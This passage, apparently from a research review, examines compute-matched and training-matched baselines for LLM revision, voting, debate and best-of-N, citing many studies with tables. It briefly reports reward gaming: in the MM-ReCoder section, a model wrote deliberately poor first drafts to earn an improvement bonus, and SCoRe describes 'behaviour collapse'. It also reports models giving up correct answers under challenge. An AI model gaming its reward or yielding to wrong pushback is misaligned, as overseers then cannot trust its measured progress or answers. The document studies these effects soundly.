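Majority voting clearly beat the model's own choice of answer for the two smaller models, but the gaps at 7 billion parameters are within the noise. The larger model caught up mainly by choosing the majority answer more often. On GSM8K, its choice differed from the majority answer on only 8 of 150 questions, compared with 30 for the smallest model. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. These percentages rest on very few questions, but they give no sign that the model's judgment had become more accurate than majority voting.

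The judge also had weaknesses that a better design might fix. Mirzaei prompted it to reply with only the number of the best solution, so it had no room to reason about the candidates. The smallest model picked the first solution listed about three-quarters of the time. Shuffling the order, or scoring each solution separately after some reasoning, would test more fairly whether models can judge their own work.

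### A revision loop that never ran

With the smallest model, ordinary Reflexion looked like one of the best methods. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K using 323 tokens, 3.9 points above the curve. But the model marked its first answer correct on every question in both benchmarks, so the loop of reflecting and retrying never ran. The score therefore measures a single answer plus a short self-assessment. When Mirzaei forced the loop to run, accuracy fell to 71.3%, 5 points below the curve at the new token count. The 3-billion-parameter model used the loop on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions.

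If a method determines when it acts, the paper should report how often it acts, as Bell and colleagues did for prompted revision.

### What limits the study

The study capped every call at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions to MATH-500 problems before they reached an answer. This hurts single answers more than votes, because a vote can still produce an answer when only some of its solutions finish. Mirzaei repeated the comparison for the largest model on the 109 questions where every run produced a readable answer. Best-of-8 had trailed voting by 2.4 points on the full set, but on these questions it led by 2.7 points, a significant difference. These questions are easier than the full set, so neither result is conclusive, but the finding that nothing beat voting depends partly on the cap.

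Each method also used one prompt and one fixed configuration. Mirzaei argues that tuning would have required the correct answers and so leaked them into the methods. That is true of tuning on the test questions, but tuning on a separate set would have avoided the problem.

The restriction to mathematics matters most for alignment. Because an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, a critique can only keep it or take a chance on changing it, whereas a letter to a customer can improve in many small ways. Mirzaei doesn't claim that Self-Refine fails at open-ended writing, and notes that it was designed largely for that purpose.

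### Earlier comparisons with equal budgets

The best-known earlier example of matching compute comes from work on debate. In the original debate paper, three agents each gave an initial answer and then debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, but the paper compared this with a vote over only three responses. In their 2023 paper on self-correction, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of 100, and added votes over as many responses as debate used.

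| Responses | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The full debate appears to score half a point higher than a vote over three samples, but it scores 5.2 points lower than a vote over nine. The second round of debate added nothing, while three more independent samples added almost 3 points.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest why debate falls behind voting as the budget grows. They ran debates with six agents and three rounds, within a budget of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. For the first six calls, debate and voting are the same procedure, so their curves coincide. After that, the agents read one another's answers, the answers become less varied, and agents that copy a shared mistake no longer provide independent votes. Debate then levels off while voting keeps improving.

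Wang and colleagues found that voting matched or beat debate and Reflexion on all five of their main benchmarks, though it only matched them on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. They used 100 questions per benchmark and gave no error bars. Mirzaei estimates that results from a sample this size are uncertain by about 3 to 8 points in either direction, so the smaller differences may be noise.

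The clearest exception is Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes partial solutions, rates them and pursues the promising ones. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, it beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4 even at equal budgets, because voting stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5 it lost to voting, apparently because the weaker model couldn't rate partial solutions well enough to make the search worthwhile.

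A model that writes code can use a program's errors to repair it. Wang and colleagues credit Olausson and colleagues (2023) with an early budget-aware study of self-repair, which plotted its success against the number of tokens generated. Voting is a poor baseline for code because two correct programs seldom match word for word. If the repair method can run tests, the natural baseline uses the same number of tokens to write new programs and returns one that passes the same tests. If the baseline can't use those tests, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of repair from the benefit of the test results.

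### Larger models and cases where revision wins

The small-model results may not hold for larger models. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models with 20 billion parameters or more. It compared 3, 6 or 9 independent solutions with the same number of successive steps, where the model reviewed and continued its earlier reasoning at each step. The successive steps scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest lead was 76.7% to 30.0%, for Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition.

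This comparison may overstate the benefit of revision. Each solution or step was limited to 4,096 tokens, and a hard competition problem can need more. A sequential run that reaches the limit can continue in its next step, but an independent solution ends there. If many independent solutions were cut off, part of the sequential runs' lead comes from letting the model finish. Sharma and Chopra also matched the number of tokens each method was allowed to write rather than the number it actually wrote, and didn't count the compute used to reread earlier steps.

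The paper's tables also conflict in places. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2024 AIME with six steps, one table has 66.7%, but another has at most 56.7% under any voting rule. The lower score would only tie with independent solutions. On GPQA Diamond, which has more questions, the leads were usually smaller, such as 1 to 2.5 points for Kimi-K2.

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* reports weaker results for revision. Its main tests used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With the same amount of arithmetic, its method tied with voting on three benchmarks and scored lower on two, by up to 7.3 points. Revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, and 49% of first revisions changed nothing, while voting collected about six times as many votes within the same budget.

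Models trained to reason before answering can also use a budget to think for longer. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 24,000 thinking tokens and divided them in four ways.

| Use of 24,000 thinking tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Three attempts and a vote | 63.3% | 60.0% |
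| One attempt, feedback and a rewrite | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Three attempts and a written synthesis | 80.0% | 73.3% |

One question is worth 3.3 points here, so the top three rows are indistinguishable. Synthesis, in which the model reads its three attempts and writes a final answer, looks better on both tests but has no clear advantage with two weaker models. Iacobacci and colleagues warn that formatting problems may have spoiled some votes. The budget also excludes the tokens the model reads.

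*Learning to Refine* (2025) controls for the candidate solutions by comparing a synthesis of four with a majority vote over the same four. The average gain from synthesis was larger for models with at least 14 billion parameters than for smaller ones. This fits Mirzaei's finding that the smallest models are worst at judging their own samples. A synthesis can also combine correct steps from different attempts, which a vote can't do.

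Training can make revision worth the compute even in a small model. In *PAG* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to check and correct its solutions through reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a vote over eight solutions, each corrected once, beat a vote over 64 uncorrected ones. If a correction takes as much compute as a new solution, the vote over corrected solutions used a quarter of the compute. In Mirzaei's study, revision with the untrained model of the same size did worse than voting, so the training probably made the difference, and the comparison should include the compute it used.

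### Teams of agents

Agent teams raise the same problem, because every extra agent writes more text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer.

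With 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 37.0% across four models and two benchmarks, while the single agent averaged 29.0%. With 500 tokens, debate averaged 38.0% and the single agent 39.0%. Tran and Kiela discount the smaller budget because it leaves almost no room to reason. They report that the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every larger budget.

They explain this with a theorem from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything a single agent has in its context and M is the set of messages that a team derives from C, then

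I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An ideal reader of C can therefore do at least as well as any reader of M. Language models are not ideal readers, however. When the context is long or full of distractions, a team that filters it may do better, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge.

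The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how hard it can be to match budgets. On one benchmark, with a requested budget of 500 tokens, debate scored 66.0% and the single agent 60.0%. But Google's interface does not strictly enforce the requested budget. A team's several calls produced more visible reasoning than a single call did, so the two systems used different amounts of compute despite having the same limit.

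### When answers cannot be counted

Most alignment tasks have no answer that a program can count, so voting isn't available. Picking one of several drafts at random gains nothing from the extra samples, so best-of-N with a scorer is a stronger baseline to compare with revision. However, more samples also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are excellent, and that one in 1,000 is a bad answer that the scorer wrongly rates above everything else. Best-of-N returns an excellent answer if it draws at least one and none of the bad ones. The probability of this is 10% for one sample, 57% for eight and 95% for 50. It then falls to 37% for 1,000 samples and almost zero for 8,000, a decline called over-optimization.

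Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the general case. They bound the shortfall in true quality, compared with a better way of answering the same prompt. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

R × K × log(R/ε) / N + ε × √N

R is the highest possible quality score and ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's answers. K measures how rarely the model produces the kind of answer the better policy would give. The left-hand term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The right-hand term grows, because a larger sample also contains more of the rare answers the scorer misjudges. The best N balances the two terms, and it is larger when the scorer is more accurate. The paper also proves that in some cases the shortfall does grow in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors, so the second term is not merely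 an artifact of the proof.

Huang, Block and colleagues then ran best-of-N with four scorers, using 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small model. The table gives the change from the model's ordinary accuracy, in per cent.

| Scorer | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
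| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

Thousands of extra samples made the model worse at GSM8K with the weakest scorer but better with the others. The paper also proposes a more cautious rule, which accepts an answer with a probability that rises with its score instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With the weakest scorer, this rule turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the noise.

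Over-optimization is therefore a reason to choose N and the scorer carefully rather than leave out the baseline. A fair baseline for a seven-call revision method is roughly best-of-6, which uses far fewer samples than the thousands in these experiments. A very bad scorer can still do harm at that size, as Mirzaei's best-of-8 results show.

The compute budget should also include the scorer's computation, and increasing it can be worthwhile. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared scorers that output a number directly with models that reason about each candidate first. Choosing from eight candidates with a reasoning evaluator matched or beat choosing from 64 with a direct scorer, for similar or less total computation. Over-optimization was also less severe with the reasoning evaluators. The tests covered mathematics, science questions and code,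 so the result may not carry over to judgments about tone or ethics.

Researchers can build an equal-cost curve for best-of-N much as Mirzaei did for voting. They draw a pool of K answers to each question, have the scorer rate each one, and have the final judge grade all of them. If the answers are sorted from the scorer's favourite down, the answer in place i wins a random draw of N with probability

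C(K − i, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and N = 2, the weights are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. If the scorer's first and third choices comply with the bank's rules, best-of-2 complies 4/6 of the time, compared with half the time for a single answer. Averaging over questions gives one point on the curve, and the cost of that point is the cost of writing and scoring N answers.

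For both best-of-N and revision, the model that picks among drafts has to be different from the final judge. Otherwise, either method could score higher because that model makes the same mistakes as the judge.

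## Training the baseline for the procedure it is tested in

Even with equal compute, a baseline may not use its extra calls well, because ordinary training teaches a model to give one good answer. If an experimenter puts such a model in a revision loop and compares it with a model trained to revise, the second model has an advantage that a larger budget for the baseline may not remove.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark in one attempt. When it was then told to correct any error in its solution, its score fell to 41.4%. A version trained to revise with the paper's method, SCoRe, scored 64.4% after revising. This version leads the original model by 23.0 points if the original has to revise, but by only 11.8 if the original may keep its first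 answer.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

A crossed design shows where such a lead comes from. In this invented example, a new method trains a model to revise, and a judge finds these percentages of answers acceptable.

| Weights | One answer | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 66% |
| New | 63% | 74% |

The headline gain is 74 − 60 = 14 points. Training alone adds 3 points and revision alone adds 6. The other 5 points appear only when the new weights and revision are combined, so they belong to the interaction between the two:

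interaction = 74 − 63 − 66 + 60 = 5

The interaction is positive here because training made the model better at revising. The same calculation gives −2 in the bank's case, where the two effects overlapped.

A paper that left out the 63% result would attribute 8 points (74 − 66) to training, while one that left out the 66% result would attribute 11 points (74 − 63) to revision. Both subtractions are correct, but each paper would be attributing the whole interaction between training and revision to only one of them.

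The interaction is also harder to measure than the other effects because it combines the noise in four scores. With 500 questions, each score in the table has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is about 4 points, so an estimate of 5 could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions for all four scores usually reduces the noise, but a convincing estimate may still require more than 500 questions.

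The table also leaves out an important baseline, the original model trained for revision with a standard method such as SFT. Without it, the table shows that training for revision helped, but not that the new method was responsible. Researchers can train this baseline on revision examples using the same questions, the same teacher and a similar amount of compute. If it scored 72% with revision, the new method would add only 2 points over standard training.

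### Models trained to revise

SCoRe's experiments come close to the full design. The method uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, only the revised answer earns a reward for being correct, and a penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. In the second, both answers earn a reward, and the revised answer gets a bonus proportional to

(score of revised answer) − (score of first answer)

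Changing a wrong answer to a right one therefore earns extra reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one incurs an extra penalty. Without such measures, the model can earn just as much reward during training by writing its best first answer and leaving it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" compares SCoRe with two kinds of SFT. STaR trains on revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the version below adds examples in which both answers were right. Pair-SFT trains on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem. The paper also includes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once.

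| Training | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| STaR | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning for one answer | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

SCoRe's 11.8-point lead over the untrained model's first answer splits into 7.4 points for training, −11.2 for revision and 15.6 for their interaction. The paper's abstract accurately reports the 15.6 as an improvement in self-correction, but a reader could easily mistake it for a rise in accuracy.

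Much of this interaction reflects the untrained model's poor performance with one instruction. That instruction begins by suggesting that the solution might contain an error, much like the leading prompts that Liu and colleagues criticised. With Self-Refine's prompts, the untrained model lost only 1 point. SCoRe was trained to respond to a correction instruction and the untrained model was not, so the difference between them includes the effect of training on that kind of prompt as well as any difference in ability to find errors.

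The model trained to answer once is the hardest baseline to beat. SCoRe leads it by 5.0 points when both revise their answers. When that model answers only once, as it was trained to, SCoRe leads by 2.6 points, or 13 problems, and uses twice as many calls. Most of SCoRe's advantage over the untrained model therefore comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, which doesn't require revision.

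Revision may help more with a larger sampling budget. With 32 solutions per problem, voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 solutions, revising each once and voting on the results raised it by 10.5. Both results come from a model that has learned to revise. A model trained to answer once might gain more from voting, so it would be useful to include one in the comparison.

The SFT baselines did poorly partly because they learned from the original model's mistakes, and the model's mistakes changed as it trained. Pair-SFT became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting new ones it had written itself. The same thing happened with code. On programs written by another model, Pair-SFT's repairs succeeded 59.8% of the time and SCoRe's 60.6%. When the models revised their own programs on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, Pair-SFT scored 54.3% and SCoRe 64.6%.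 Testing only the repair of other models' programs would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

Kumar and colleagues tried to give every training method the same number of sampled answers and updates, which is the right kind of match for this comparison. They also kept settings such as the learning rate fixed between runs, but settings that suit one method may not suit another (see "Equal effort in tuning").

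### Longer revision loops and their baselines

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, trained models to improve an answer over five attempts. In their method, RISE, the current model makes several attempts at a problem. A better next attempt then comes from either a stronger model or the best of several samples from the same model. Fine-tuning gives more weight to successful attempts, and the process repeats with the updated model, so the training data reflect its current mistakes. Qu and colleagues found that imitating another model's revisions was not enough, which agrees with the SCoRe results.

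On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both trained to revise their answers, improved by 17.7% and 23.9% over five attempts. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, improved by 4.6%. An untrained model is therefore a weak baseline when the procedure allows this many attempts. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five existing models with up to five passes and found that revisions after the first added almost nothing.

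A better baseline for RISE is a model that uses the same compute for independent attempts. Qu and colleagues included such baselines and report that RISE beat several of them. The comparison matters because RISE can take a majority vote over all its attempts so far, so part of its gain over the first attempt may come from voting. RISE also has a mode that stops as soon as an answer checker accepts the answer, and results from that mode have the same oracle problem as the early self-correction experiments.

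The source of the improved answers may also matter. When Mistral 7B learned entirely from its own answers, it gained 6.6%. When RISE uses a stronger teacher, its baseline should therefore have access to that teacher too.

Training for revision can also distort the first answer, which makes the gain between drafts an unreliable measure. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a model trained to write code that reproduces a chart. When the training reward included a small bonus for improving on the first draft, the model began to write extremely poor first drafts, since a bad draft is easy to improve. Under a different training scheme, the model instead repeated its first output in 63% of cases, and revision improved the average score by only 0.05%. Papers should therefore report the quality of the first and final answers separately and compare the first answer with that of a model trained to answer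 once.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) is the closest of these studies to an alignment problem. It measured whether models give up correct answers when somebody disagrees, using 327 questions and 17 challengers, most of them other language models. When the model was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time, and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%.

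Abbasloo and Cheng's method trains a model to answer, argue against its own answer, rule on that argument and then answer again. The baselines included reinforcement learning for accuracy alone and a retrained version of SCoRe. All the trained models started from the same weights and used the same data and the same answer checker, and each result averages three training runs. In the test, every model received the same request to rule on the argument before giving its final answer. This could have favoured the model trained with the new method, which had practised giving such rulings, so Abbasloo and Cheng also ran the other models without the request. Those models did no better without it, and on Qwen3-8B they did worse.

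Accuracy training improved first answers, but the trained model gave up correct ones about as often as the original, as did the model trained with SCoRe. The new method reduced the share of correct answers given up by 25.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 36.1 on Gemma-2 9B, averaged over eleven frontier challengers.

These baselines had equal data, but only the new method had practised facing an opposing argument. The most informative comparison is therefore an ablation that kept the exchange but removed the content of the disagreement and the training signal that depended on it. The ablated version lost between half and two-thirds of the gain. Practice with the format seems to explain a substantial part of the improvement, and practice with real arguments the rest.

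### Why a better single answer can be worse under best-of-N

A similar mismatch arises when researchers draw many samples. Suppose that one model always answers half of the questions well and never answers the others well. Another answers every question well 30% of the time. With one sample, they score 50% and 30%. With eight samples and a scorer that always recognises a good answer, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores

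1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%

Best-of-N benefits from variety among samples, which ordinary training tends to reduce. Raising a model's chance of answering a question well from 50% to 90% greatly helps a user who gets one answer, but it makes almost no difference when choosing the best of 100 samples, because at least one would almost certainly have been good anyway.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, changed SFT to take this into account. Their method multiplies the update from each training example by a weight that reflects how much it would help after sampling. If the model produces the correct answer with probability p and will get N attempts, the weight is

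N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With 64 attempts, an example the model gets right 1% of the time has a weight of 0.72. An example it gets right 10% of the time has a weight of only 0.008, because 64 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. Training therefore concentrates on the hard examples.

The table compares Mistral 7B models fine-tuned on MATH with ordinary SFT and with weights for different numbers of attempts. It shows how often at least one sample was correct.

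| Training | 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.8% | 37.9% | 59.8% |
| Weighted for 4 attempts | 15.2% | 39.9% | 63.8% |
| Weighted for 16 attempts | 14.5% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Weighted for 64 attempts | 13.5% | 38.7% | 67.6% |

The model weighted for 64 attempts is the worst with one sample and the best with 64. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the differences at 64 samples are convincing. A new method tested with 64 samples against ordinary SFT could lead by almost 8 points just because its training suited the test. The weighting adds no sampling during SFT, so a baseline could use it with little extra compute.

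These figures depend on a perfect checker, which alignment tasks lack. The gains were smaller with a majority vote, which needs no checker. With 64 votes, ordinary SFT scored 23.9% and the best weighted model scored 26.2%. That model was weighted for 16 votes, and it beat the one weighted for 64. Ousherovitch and Tewari attribute this partly to noisier training updates when N is large. A baseline trained for the number of samples used in the test is therefore not always the strongest.

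Ousherovitch and Tewari extended earlier work on SFT to reinforcement learning and to best-of-N, where answers have a quality score instead of being right or wrong. They tested best-of-N by training models to design protein sequences with properties complementary to those of a given sequence. With one sample, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had an average reward of 7.26, and the model trained for best-of-4 had 5.82. When the best of four samples was used, the average was 8.02 for the ordinary model and 9.05 for the best-of-4 model. The rewards come from a formula, so this setting still avoids the errors of an LLM judge.

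### Putting the inference procedure into the objective

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, worked out the general theory for alignment. Let π be the trained model, π₀ the model before training and T the inference procedure, such as best-of-4. T turns each model's ordinary answers into the answers that a user would receive. The inference-time win rate, W, is the probability that an answer from T(π) beats one from T(π₀), with ties counting as half. The aim is to maximise

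W(T(π), T(π₀)) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL measures how far the new model has moved from the old one and β sets the penalty for moving. Standard alignment training corresponds to the case where T does nothing.

The paper proves that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can solve this problem if it uses a suitably transformed reward, R. The best model gives answer y a probability proportional to

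π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the rate at which the win rate rises as the model gives y more probability. Calculating R exactly is impractical because it depends on the model that training has yet to find. Balashankar and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

1. Draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the original model.
2. Replace the reward of a new answer with u, the share of those 100 answers that it beats.
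3. Transform u to suit the procedure, for example into e^(10u) for best-of-4.
4. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with the transformed reward.

The transformation gives much more weight to the best answers. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile raises e^(10u) by about 255, while moving from the 90th to the 100th raises it by about 13,900. This suits best-of-4, which returns an answer from the bottom half of the model's range only when all four samples fall there, which happens about 6% of the time.

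For safety, the relevant procedure may be worst-of-N, because an attacker can ask for many answers and use the most harmful one. Balashankar and colleagues therefore also trained a model for worst-of-N, where the transformed reward focuses training on improving the worst answers. A model trained for best-of-N could be a poor choice here because its training does little to discourage rare bad answers.

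They compared their method with several alignment training methods designed for single answers. Its best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than the strongest baseline's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization. On harmlessness, its worst-of-N win rate was up to 5% higher. A larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, judged the answers.

These gains roughly show how much worse a baseline can do when it isn't trained for the inference procedure. They may overstate the effect on helpfulness and harmlessness, because replacing rewards with percentiles also improved single answers there. On summarization, that step alone only matched the rival methods, so the 8% gain is better evidence that training for best-of-4 helped.

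### Preparing every model for the test

A model can also be unprepared for the test's subject or question format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes fine-tuning every model, before comparing them, on the same relevant examples, which resemble the test but do not include its questions.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 models that had undergone only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. For the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, both differences shrank to half a point. The newer models had apparently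 seen more material that resembled the tests.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then deliberately recreated the effect. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the relevant examples, which put them 8.6 points ahead of the unmodified versions on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups reduced each lead to 0.6 points. This is good evidence that equal preparation can remove an advantage gained by practicing the task.

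In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, trying three learning rates and choosing the best version on held-out examples. Fine-tuning increased the agreement between rankings for 274 of 276 benchmark pairs and raised the average Kendall's tau from 0.52 to 0.76. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and about 88% after.

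Rankings that agree more are not necessarily better for every purpose. A single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before preparation and 86% afterwards, and it was related to pretraining compute. The prepared scores are therefore useful for choosing a model to develop further. They are less useful for judging the training that came after pretraining, since preparation removes some of its effects.

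The choice of preparation data also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs one labelled example. The model learns the task format from that example through reinforcement learning, then trains on the benchmark's questions, treating the majority answer among its own samples as correct.

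Before this preparation, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points higher than the original model. Afterwards the difference almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger teacher, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

The scores before preparation came from the original papers, so part of the 27 points may reflect different evaluation settings. The preparation is also a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like some of the methods it was used to assess. The experiment therefore shows that the original model could reach a similar level with very little labelled data, but it doesn't show that the earlier fine-tuning had no effect. Because the preparation relies on majority answers, it can't prepare a model for open-ended writing.

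Equal preparation may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models competition between developers as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test produces a unique equilibrium in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

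### When preparation makes the comparison worse

Fine-tuning the baseline is a mistake if the main claim made for the new method is that it needs no training. A company might use a revision prompt precisely because it has no training data or can't change the weights. A fine-tuned model may give better answers, but testing one doesn't show what the company can achieve with a prompt. The fair baseline is another procedure that needs no training, with equal information and compute.

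Reflect-Reasoning is meant to follow unfamiliar constitutions, so fine-tuning a baseline on the test constitution would give the baseline practice that Reflect-Reasoning didn't have.

Preparation can also erase the behaviour under study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one training method makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably than another. If both models are then fine-tuned on examples of good refusals, they may behave alike, whatever the first method achieved. The researcher could instead use harmless questions to teach both models the answer format. This gives them equal practice with the test and leaves most of the refusal training intact. The researcher still needs to measure refusal rates before and after, because fine-tuning on harmless material can change them.

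Finally, some users need to know how a model behaves as supplied. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping direct evaluation for this purpose and point out that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult. A customer who can't fine-tune a model benefits little from knowing how well it would perform after fine-tuning.

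## Equal effort in tuning

A baseline trained for the right procedure can still do badly if nobody looked for good settings. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and often some settings specific to the method. Researchers usually try several combinations and report the best result. If they try 50 for their own method and one for the baseline, their method can score higher because of the extra search alone.

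### What a search adds to a score

Suppose a researcher trains a model several times with equally good settings, so that the scores differ only by luck. If the luck is independent across runs and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best score exceeds the average by these amounts.

| Number of runs | Best score minus average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ |
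| 100 | 2.51σ |

Lambert's figures for Olmo 3 put σ between 0.25 and 1.5 points on most evaluations. If σ is 1 point, a method with 30 runs will on average score 2 points higher than an identical method with one run. Going from one run to ten adds about 1.5σ to the expected lead, and going from ten to 100 adds only another 1σ.

In practice some settings really are better than others. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality across the settings tried, and m the multiplier from the table. If quality also follows a normal distribution, picking the highest score gives

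apparent gain = m × √(τ² + σ²)

real gain = m × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

over an average setting. With 30 settings and σ = 1 point, the gains are as follows.

| Spread in true quality (τ) | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 points | 6.5 | 5.8 |

Testing the chosen model on fresh questions removes the part of the apparent gain that came from luck on the questions used to choose it. It doesn't remove the real gain from tuning, so a clean test set can't make up for an untuned baseline. When settings matter a lot, as in the bottom row, nearly all of the unfair advantage remains.

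Luck in training can still affect results on new questions. Some runs end with slightly better weights because of the random order of the training data. Those weights stay better on new questions, but training again with the same settings may not reproduce them. A claim about a method, rather than one trained model, therefore also needs new training runs.

LLM judges are a further problem in alignment research because they make the same mistakes on new questions as on old ones. If a judge overrates a certain style, a search over 100 settings will tend to find settings that produce it. A different judge or human raters can expose this.

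### Eight preference losses with the same search

The most relevant audit for alignment covers preference optimization. Since DPO appeared, researchers have proposed many alternatives that differ in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them under a common procedure.

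Each method gives an answer a score, r, based on how probable the model finds it. Four of the losses are pairwise, which means that they depend only on the gap between the preferred answer, w, and the rejected one, l. The other four are pointwise and push the two scores up and down separately. Typical versions are

pairwise loss = −log g(β × (r(w) − r(l)))

pointwise loss = −log g(β × r(w)) − log g(−β × r(l))

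where g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The setting β controls how soon training loses interest in a pair. In the pairwise version, the update is proportional to 1 − g(β × gap). For a gap of 2, this factor is 12% if β is 1 but 45% if β is 0.1, so a small β keeps training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no adjustable β and combined SFT and preference training in a single stage. The others do SFT first. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO and ASFT a separate SFT stage, then trained them on only the preference part of the loss. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, as scored by an LLM judge, on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult requests.

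| Method | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | One stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| ORPO | Separate SFT | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| ASFT | One stage | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| ASFT | Separate SFT | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| DPO | Separate SFT | 23.4% | 17.5% |

In its original form, ORPO trails DPO by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. When both use the same training pipeline, ORPO leads by 0.7 points, which is within the noise. A researcher who compared the published recipes would have attributed the gap to ORPO's loss function, when it came from how the training was organised.

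Extra tuning doesn't explain the 9.3-point rise from one-stage to two-stage ORPO. The one-stage version was tried with 24 combinations of settings and up to two passes through the data, while the two-stage version was tried with three learning rates. But the best learning rate for one-stage ORPO was the highest one tried, so a wider search might have raised its 14.8% score. The one-stage score is still the relevant one for somebody who wants to train in one stage, since the higher score requires a second stage.

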